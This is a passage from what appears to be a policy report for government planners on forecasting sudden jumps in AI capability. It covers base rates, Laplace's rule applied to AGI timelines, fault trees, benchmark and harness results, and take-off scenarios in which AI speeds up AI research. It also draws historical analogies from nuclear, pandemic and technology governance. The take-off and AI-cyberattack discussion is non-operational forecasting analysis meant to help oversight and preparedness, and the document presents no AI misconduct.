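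Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field like AI. On METR's older trend, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time doubled every seven months. If that length rose overnight from one hour to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, it would have doubled a little over seven times. That is about four years of progress at the old rate, which falls short of even the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network that made the method famous, appeared in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier contest results to compare. The study's base rate is too high for ordinary technologies, because of how the researchers chose them, and may be too low for the AI jumps that would worry a government.

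Large jumps were also more common in some types of measure than in others. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of those had a large jump. Six tracked something closer to what people wanted from the product, and none of those did. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the ship's owners never filled its holds and that it lost money for years. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but a jump on an AI test is still weaker evidence than a jump in the useful or harmful work done.

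Grace also shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. Aeroplanes then became faster every year, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly the 1,600 miles. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. People could have foreseen this jump by following the speed and range of aeroplanes rather than only the Atlantic record. Similarly, an AI system that lacks one ability needed for a cyberattack may improve unnoticed in the others until it gains the missing one.

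### The rule of succession

Sometimes planners have no past cases, only a run of years in which the event did not happen. Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a yearly probability of zero, which can't be right for something that could still happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this by adding imaginary observations to the real ones.

In a more general version of his rule, the planner imagines one year in which the event happened and b years in which it did not. The chance of the event in the first real year is then 1/(1 + b). After n real years without it, the chance that the next year is also quiet is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). To find the chance of m quiet years in a row, multiply:

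(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m) = (b + n)/(b + n + m)

Everything in the middle cancels. The chance that the event happens within m years is what remains:

m/(b + n + m)

Suppose the electricity regulator has gone ten years without an AI-assisted blackout and wants the chance of one in the next three.

| b | Assumed chance in the first year | Chance within 3 years, after 10 quiet years | The same, after 20 quiet years |
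|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21% | 13% |
| 9 | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The regulator's record is the same in every row, but the answer ranges from 21% to 0.3% depending on the assumption about the first year. If the regulator started by thinking the event very unlikely, even ten more years without it barely change the figure.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to the arrival of AGI. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, which gave 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020. Under Laplace's own assumption, b = 1, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

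Davidson rejected that figure. The same assumption would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99%.

He therefore looked for a more realistic first-year chance in several reference classes. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, for which he listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. He settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives about a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. His central estimate of 1 in 300 gives about 4%.

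He then changed what counted as a trial. With the same central estimate, the chance rose to 8% when he counted growth in research effort and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so the years ahead would contain more trials than the same number of past years. In the regulator's case, if attackers will make three times as many attempts each year as before, the next three years count as nine, and the 2.7% in the table becomes 7.6%.

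Davidson's final estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He called his arguments for the first-year chance fairly weak and thought people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out another weakness, which is that the model assumes each trial has the same chance of success. If someone counts trials from ancient times, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the model makes AGI as likely in any ancient year as in a modern one. Davidson avoids this by giving the early years less weight.

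He left out all evidence of how close AI was to AGI because he wanted a starting point that others could adjust. By late 2026, forecasters were arguing mostly about that evidence, so his 8% is mainly of historical interest. He also concluded that decades without AGI are not strong evidence against its arrival in the next decade or two, and that conclusion is still useful. In his model, anyone who puts the chance much below 5% must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

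### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

An event that has never happened may consist of smaller events that happen often. In the early 1970s, engineers couldn't estimate the frequency of core meltdowns at American power reactors by counting past ones, but they had some records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies failed.

They combined these records in two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backward to the faults that could cause it. The engineer roughly adds the probabilities of two faults if either is enough to cause the failure, and multiplies them if both must occur.

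Suppose an emergency cooling system fails only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a flood that would stop both, the total is about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an estimate that leaves it out would be precise but far too low.

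Engineers at first used fault trees mainly to compare designs. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they had too little data, and might have overlooked too many possible accidents, to trust the overall probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, went further and calculated the probability of a meltdown. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the three-year, $3m study. The Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and some of its officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the 1975 study's executive summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed.

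In 1977, after heavy criticism of the study, the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the uncertainty ranges around them were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures. It also did not account for people's ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look higher than it was.

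Lewis and colleagues added that no one can prove a fault tree complete. An analyst can at most show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever is missing contributes little. They were not convinced that the study had done this for fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start.

The industry disputed part of the criticism. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an Electric Power Research Institute report that found the ranges perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its ranges 13 times too narrow. If that is right, the study overstated the risk from reactors and greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

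The diagrams were more useful than the total. The study had identified small leaks of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. In March 1979 a small loss of coolant and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Official inquiries then called for more use of the method. Lewis and colleagues had already suggested that, when data are poor, analysts should use it to map the ways an accident could unfold, state the limits of what is known and avoid numerical estimates where nobody can support them.

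### Splitting AI research into tasks

Planners can analyse the feedback loop in AI research in a similar way. They can measure how well AI does the parts of research, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results, even though they can't observe it doing all of the research alone.

Suppose writing code takes 40% of a laboratory's time, designing and interpreting experiments takes 30%, and waiting for experiments to run on its chips takes 30%. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 64 days, and research goes about 1.6 times as fast. If AI also makes design and interpretation ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days, and research goes about 2.7 times as fast. Even if both became instantaneous, the 30 days of waiting would remain, so research could not go more than about 3.3 times as fast. Knowing that AI writes code ten times faster therefore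 helps little in estimating the overall speedup unless the other shares are also known.

The problems that Lewis and colleagues found in reactor analysis apply here too. Three unautomated tasks might each have a 20% chance of being automated within the next year. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are automated is 0.8%. But a single improvement in how models check their own work might allow all three to be automated, and then the chance is close to 20%. The list of tasks may also be incomplete, because people do many small things that nobody lists until a machine fails to do them, such as noticing that a result looks too good.

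Splitting a forecast into steps adds little when there is no data on the individual steps. Davidson tried versions of his model in which AGI required several steps. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early decades, but later came within a factor of two of the simple version, because the model included no information about how many steps were left.

### What AI test results show

AI developers and outside groups publish a lot of data on AI capability. In 2026, two of the best-known measures gave very different impressions.

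ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which an AI system has to work out the rules for itself. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in September, using the standard set-up, so the two scores are directly comparable. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

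That looks like a jump, but the test was too new to have an established trend, and the scores are also consistent with steady improvement. If the odds of success tripled every month, a score of 0.5% in March would rise to 29% after four months and 55% after five. ARC Prize's figure for Claude Opus 5 in late July was 30.16%, and GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. Many other curves would fit three points. But any test scored from 0% to 100% will tend to show slow progress at first, then a steep rise, then slow progress near the top, even when the underlying ability improves steadily.

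Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. As Globaia explains, the index uses the same results to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Only the distances between scores have meaning, because Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new data.

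The best score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. GPT-6 Astra was therefore close to trend on the index, even though it did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

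Both results can be right, since a large gain in one ability has little effect on an average of many. A smooth index shouldn't much reassure a ministry worried about cyberattacks, while a ministry planning for changes across the whole economy shouldn't give too much weight to a single test. The index also can't show small jumps. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, is almost three points wide, equivalent to more than two months of progress.

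The index does show a change of pace in 2024. A planner who kept assuming the older rate of 8 points a year would have forecast about 14 points too low after two years, which is nearly two years of progress at that rate. Grace describes the same pattern in superconductors, where a surprising discovery in the 1980s mattered mostly because much faster progress followed. A lasting change of pace can do as much damage to a plan with a deadline as a sudden jump, and it is harder to notice at the time.

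METR's task lengths show a similar pattern, but the rate depends on the starting date. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. But OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already reached 3.5 minutes, and counting from then gives a doubling time of about four and a half months. The office cautions that these are software tasks, that a 50% success rate is only partial reliability, and that the figures do not imply the same independence in other kinds of work.

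Cyber capability is especially relevant to governments because it can quickly lead to harm. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of tasks AI agents complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. Results on the institute's own cyber tasks were above the earlier trend. The size of a measured gain also depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's figures, collected by the programmer Simon Willison, scores rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 78.5% to 100% on one hacking test, ExploitBench, and from 30.3% to 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. OpenAI was reporting on its own products, and ExploitBench cannot measure any further gain because the score is already at its maximum.

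Other measures are reaching the same limit. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Planners may therefore lack a reliable measure just as AI capability enters the range that matters most.

### The software around the model

ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. The harness that produced the higher score kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. It also cost less to run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

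The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Much of the apparent leap between the two models therefore came from a difference in software. With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the more generous harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

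OpenAI had already raised the issue in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires a standard set-up without any provider's special settings.

Both positions are reasonable because they suit different purposes. The standard harness is better for measuring a trend across models, but a government that wants to know what an attacker could do needs the best set-up an attacker could build. The case also shows that an AI system's capabilities may rise sharply months after release without a new model, so a rule that requires tests only before release would miss the change.

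### When all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Researchers argued about apparent jumps well before 2026. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

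In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed claims that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They found that over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. When they used more test questions, they found that the smaller models did better than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

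Their argument explains many of the jumps in test scores, but the all-or-nothing score is often closest to the harm, as it is for the power station's defenders. Finding a smooth measure after a jump is also easier than knowing beforehand which one to watch.

A simple model shows how a smooth measure can help. If a system gets each step right with probability s, and the steps are independent, it completes k steps with probability s^k. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then:

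k = ln(0.5)/ln(s)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% accuracy, that length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. Each time the error rate halves, the length roughly doubles. If the error rate halved every few months, task length would therefore show the kind of exponential growth that METR observes, even though accuracy per step would barely appear to change. Someone who tracked the error rate could estimate when a 100-step attack would become feasible.

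The formula's weak point is its assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. AI agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. They can also misunderstand the goal at the start and get everything after that wrong. A planner can check which effect is stronger by comparing the formula's predictions with results on complete tasks of several lengths.

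### Gradual, rapid and bottlenecked take-off

The largest jump that planners consider is a take-off, in which AI capability accelerates sharply, usually because AI systems have begun to improve AI. The Government Office for Science's three paths to 2030 are slower progress, a continuation of the present trend, and a take-off. It does not estimate how likely each is.

People who expect gradual progress rely mainly on history. In a review written before it finished its study of 38 trends, AI Impacts put the default chance of a large jump around the arrival of AGI quite low. It found the arguments that AGI differs from other technologies uncompelling, though "not decisively so". At that point it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. The finished study found far more, but AI Impacts had picked trends it thought likely to contain them. The index also supports the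 gradual view, since even a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra stayed near the trend. That trend is already fast, so gradual progress would still be fast.

The case for a rapid take-off depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of AI capability doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for successive doublings |
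|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the first row, progress accelerates so much that the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within four years. Some resource would run out before then, but a great deal could change first. In the last row, progress slows down even though the feedback loop exists, so evidence that AI helps with AI research is not enough to predict a take-off. Planners would also need to know how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and no one has measured that for research without humans.

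AI progress has been faster since 2024, which supporters of the rapid view can cite as a sign that trends in AI do bend upwards. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. People developed both, so the change shows that a new method can nearly double the pace, but it doesn't show that AI has started to improve itself.

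On the bottleneck view, whatever AI cannot speed up will limit the whole process, as the 30 days of waiting did in the laboratory example. The limit might be chips, data or the time experiments take. Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, takes a middle position in a 2026 article, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*. A bottleneck can also be temporary, because a laboratory short of chips has a strong reason to find experiments that need fewer of them.

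A rapid take-off and a bottlenecked one would look much the same at first. In the invented laboratory, research would speed up by 2.7 times in either case, and an index of test scores could not show whether the speed-up was about to stall at 3.3 times or keep growing. The share of time researchers spend waiting for chips or data would be more informative, but only the developers have those records. Sarma and colleagues want developers to track how much of their own research is automated, in a standard form that they could share if necessary. They expect competition and fear of regulation to make individual companies reluctant, and think outsiders working from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

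## Using historical analogies

When planners have too few past cases to calculate a base rate, they can still study how one or two of them unfolded and ask whether the present case might go the same way. People often make such comparisons hastily and stop at the first one that supports what they already want to do. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved at Eastport, Maine. The agency's officials relied on Milford Haven, a British oil port that they considered the most comparable site, and did not examine any others. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

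### Neustadt and May's procedure

The Harvard historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials who have to decide under pressure. They wanted staff to work through a few short exercises before anyone argued about what to do.

Suppose an AI developer tells the electricity regulator that an unreleased model has found flaws in the software that controls the grid. Someone compares this to the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because old programs stored years as two digits.

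| Step | In the regulator's case |
|---|---|
| Sort beliefs about the present into known, unclear and presumed | Known: engineers have confirmed nine flaws. Unclear: whether other models can find them. Presumed: attackers are months behind. |
| List likenesses to the past case | The flaws are in old software, many companies share them, and engineers can repair them in advance |
| List differences | The millennium bug had a fixed date, nobody was trying to set it off, and publishing the flaw helped no attacker |
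| Ask what the differences mean for the plan | Repair the most dangerous flaws first, and keep the list secret until then |
| Put odds on each presumption | One engineer would bet 9 to 1 that attackers are months behind, another only even money |
| Ask what new fact would change a presumption | An attack that uses one of the nine flaws |

The order matters because the opening lists keep attention on what the problem is before people turn to solutions, according to The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a guide for military planners. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports May's advice that a group should keep talking until it has at least three similarities and three differences. Stating odds helps because two people who both say "probably" may have very different estimates in mind, as the two engineers do.

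Neustadt and May's best example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. They also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped both as less instructive. Neustadt and May chose this case knowing it had ended well, and Donato warns against crediting the outcome entirely to the use of history.

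### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one that scientists then thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. Doctors confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested about 230 soldiers had caught it.

In 1976, American officials based their plans for swine flu on the 1918 pandemic. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that projections showed a million American deaths, roughly double the usual estimate at the time of half a million for 1918, to allow for population growth. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135m. Vaccination began on 1 October. By 16 December, when the government suspended it, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and no pandemic had come. Investigators later counted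 532 vaccinated people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, of whom 32 died. Some would have fallen ill without the vaccine, and the investigators put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

A list of differences was possible before Ford's announcement:

| | 1918 | March 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Across the world within months | No known outbreak beyond one base |
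| Treatment | No antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many patients | Antibiotics widely available |
| Vaccine | None that worked | Manufacturers could make one in months |
| Setting | Wartime, with crowded camps and troopships | Peacetime |

Officials still had reason to act despite these differences. Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the government, reported that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Even a 2% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 20,000 lives, enough to justify making a vaccine. But the row on spread would have separated two decisions that officials treated as one. Manufacturers had to start in spring to have doses by autumn, but vaccination could have waited for signs that the virus was spreading.

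Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everyone. The programme went ahead without an agreed answer, and Neustadt and May later named the last step of their procedure "Alexander's question". Supporters of immediate vaccination reasonably argued that influenza might spread faster than doctors could give the injections. Ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of the population, so a plan to stockpile the vaccine would have needed a trigger for starting injections early enough to allow for that delay.

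### Structured analogies

Neustadt and May argued from cases, but Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong ran an experiment. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised any that readers might recognise and listed three to six possible outcomes for each of the eight.

Some of the experts Green and Armstrong recruited were given a list of possible outcomes and picked the one they expected. Others wrote down as many similar cases as they could, noted the likenesses and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one on the list. Green and Armstrong then always forecast the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

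| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave one case | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), reports the same accuracy figures as the earlier version, both for unaided experts and for those who used structured analogies. Experts who used analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. They were right 92% of the time in the dam dispute, against 50% for unaided experts, but did worse in the nurses' dispute, at 57% against 73%.

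The fixed rule also mattered. Experts who listed analogies and then made their own forecasts were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where they went against their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Neither working with colleagues nor long experience in conflict management helped. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that unaided experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence ones 41%.

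The evidence is thin because it covers only eight conflicts and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who can recall two similar cases may also know more about the subject, which would explain some of the gain. The method was still wrong more than half the time.

The experiment also concerned choices that people made in disputes, whereas a capability jump is partly a technical event. Nobody has direct experience of such a jump, so planners cannot recruit the kind of expert who scored 60%. They can use the method for narrower questions about how people would react, such as whether rival AI developers would keep to a joint pause, because former trade negotiators and arms inspectors have direct experience of similar agreements. Green and Armstrong suggest asking at least five experts, and their results support having each one work alone.

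### When a past case is good evidence

Holyoak (2021), in *Analogy*, defines two situations as analogous if they share a pattern of relationships, even though the things related are different. Darwin compared breeders choosing animals with nature "selecting" among species, and the comparison worked because variation and selective reproduction operate in both. A historical analogy helps a planner only if the mechanism that produced the past outcome also operates in the present case, however many surface similarities the two cases share.

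The Oklo uranium deposit in Gabon passes this test unusually well. Engineers who want to bury nuclear waste need to know how far it will move through rock over hundreds of thousands of years, and no experiment can last that long. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from Gabon contained slightly too little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. About two billion years ago, when uranium-235 was more plentiful, groundwater seeping through the rich ore had allowed chain reactions to start, and these used up some of the isotope, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years. They left plutonium and many of the same waste products as a modern nuclear power station, with no container around them.

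Scientists could therefore measure where each element went. Most of the uranium stayed in place, and the plutonium moved at most a few metres before it decayed. Much of the caesium, strontium and xenon escaped. The comparison is credible because uranium oxide reacts with water and rock the same way today as it did then.

The Oklo analogy is weaker where conditions differ. The water at Oklo contained little oxygen, and uranium dissolves more easily when oxygen is present. Oklo is thus better evidence for the deep, oxygen-poor granite that Finland and Sweden chose than for Yucca Mountain, the proposed American site, where air reaches the rock. Also, a deposit that had dissolved would have left little to find, so Oklo proves that rock can hold nuclear waste for two billion years but not that it usually does.

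AI planners can't rely on anything as stable as chemistry, because laws, companies and rivalries change. For each proposed analogy, they can still ask which mechanism is supposed to carry over to AI.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One popular strategy is to control a scarce physical ingredient. States limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by tracking enriched uranium and plutonium, and for AI they would track advanced chips. Many writers also propose an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

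Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on an input that few suppliers can make. The nuclear record is encouraging. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recalls that Kennedy feared 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired the weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. But a thief can copy a stolen AI model as often as he likes, which he can't do with a bomb. Chips also emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Chip controls therefore resemble nuclear controls while a model is being trained, but much less once it exists.

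Deterrence is another borrowed strategy. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state tries to dominate through AI for fear that rivals could sabotage its data centres. A state can detect a nuclear launch and still retaliate, but it can sabotage an AI project in time only if it knows how advanced the project is. Rival states might not detect a capability jump inside a company.

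Critics say that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that history can also supply concepts, widen the range of options people consider, and warn them what not to do. Her main example of what not to do is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz is right that two technologies can differ in most respects and still provide a useful warning, but the cause of the failure must be present in both. The Baruch Plan is relevant because a country that is behind in AI would have the same reason to distrust rules written by the country that is ahead.

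Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from this that a developer should not leave safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind. Theft may help rivals even more with AI, since they could steal the finished product.

Writers who study nuclear power tend to recommend licences, compulsory insurance and near-miss reports for AI. One proposal would require developers to show that their risks are below a set limit before they proceed. In both fields, near misses can reveal faults before a disaster. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, so reports about it may go out of date sooner than reports about a reactor, which may run for decades on much the same design.

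### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economist Paul David used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work. This change required new buildings and skills, and electricity did not supply half of factory power until about 1920.

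Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, whether or not they invented it. In his account, the United States rose in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, although Germany had the stronger science. A similar strategy for AI would be to broaden technical education and help firms adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect slow adoption, want governments to strengthen society's defences and are sceptical of limiting powerful AI to a few trusted developers.

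The shared mechanism is that organisations must change how they work before they benefit. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Physical construction delays software much less.

The main gap in the electricity analogy is that it doesn't account for attackers. A criminal group does not have to consult a regulator or redesign a factory before it uses a new hacking tool. If the analogy holds for hospitals and power companies, these defenders will adopt AI more slowly than attackers, which makes a capability jump more dangerous in the short run.

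### The internet, encryption and genetic engineering

Vermeer compares nuclear technology with three other cases, and finds that each fits a different kind of AI.

Under a governance model based on the internet, government would pay for early research and then let engineers set open standards. American agencies funded the first networks and handed the main one to private operators in 1995. Like AI, the internet was mostly software and had mainly civilian uses. But its early developers saw no overt threat to human safety, whereas people have worried about dangerous AI from the start. Vermeer therefore recommends this model only if AI turns out to pose minimal risks. Even then, governments may not get the standards they want. The engineers who set internet standards once refused an American request to change them so that officials could lawfully intercept messages.

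The history of encryption shows what can happen when a government tries to contain software. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until around the end of the 1990s. Determined users obtained it anyway, American firms lost sales, and the deliberately weakened export versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Because software is easy to copy, encryption is a better analogy than nuclear weapons for AI models that anyone can download. It is a poor analogy for the stage before release, because a programmer can write an encryption program on an ordinary computer but cannot train a leading AI model on one.

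Genetic engineering is the usual precedent for a pause in research. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, worried that modified microbes might cause cancer, and voluntarily stopped some experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming them. Everyone had observed the pause, and Vermeer attributes this to a small research community, a narrow technical question and trusted bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Later attempts to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies involved more stakeholders and harder ethical questions, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had produced some.

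AI researchers have warned about their own work, as the biologists did. But when Vermeer wrote in 2024, AI researchers had no similar agreement on the risks, and developers had ignored a public call for a pause, even some who had signed it. Biologists also handled cell cultures and human subjects, which existing rules covered, so an AI pause would need some other way to check that people had stopped.

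The best precedent depends partly on what an AI system costs to build, which can change. Nuclear-style controls may suit a capability that only three companies can afford this year. If the cost falls or someone publishes a model with the same capability, the encryption precedent becomes more relevant, perhaps before a treaty based on nuclear controls takes effect.

### Does self-accelerating research make precedents useless?

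The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considers historical analogies of limited use for advanced AI. Its reasons include the unusual speed of progress and the prospect that AI will improve AI. Machine tools used to make better machine tools and computers used to design faster chips are partial precedents, but people remained in charge of each round. Dynamos did not design better dynamos, so a planner who used electricity to estimate how fast AI research could go would leave out the most important mechanism.

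People who expect slow adoption can reply that faster research does not remove delays in adoption. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop an AI system, a hospital then needs 36 months to approve it and retrain staff, and a criminal group needs one month to start using it.

| | Development takes 12 months | Development takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital using the system after | 48 months | 37 months |
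| Criminal group using it after | 13 months | 2 months |

With research 12 times as fast, the hospital's wait falls by less than a quarter and the criminals' wait falls by 85%. An AI laboratory is closer to the criminals' position than to the hospital's, because it can use its own system for research without waiting for outside customers or approvals.

Both sides are therefore partly right. Past technologies are reasonable evidence about how long hospitals, utilities and ministries take to change, but poor evidence about how fast research moves inside an AI developer or about harm that needs no institution's cooperation. They would be weaker evidence about institutions if AI could also do the approving and retraining, though laws that require a human to sign would still take time to change.

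### Turning two analogies into two scenarios

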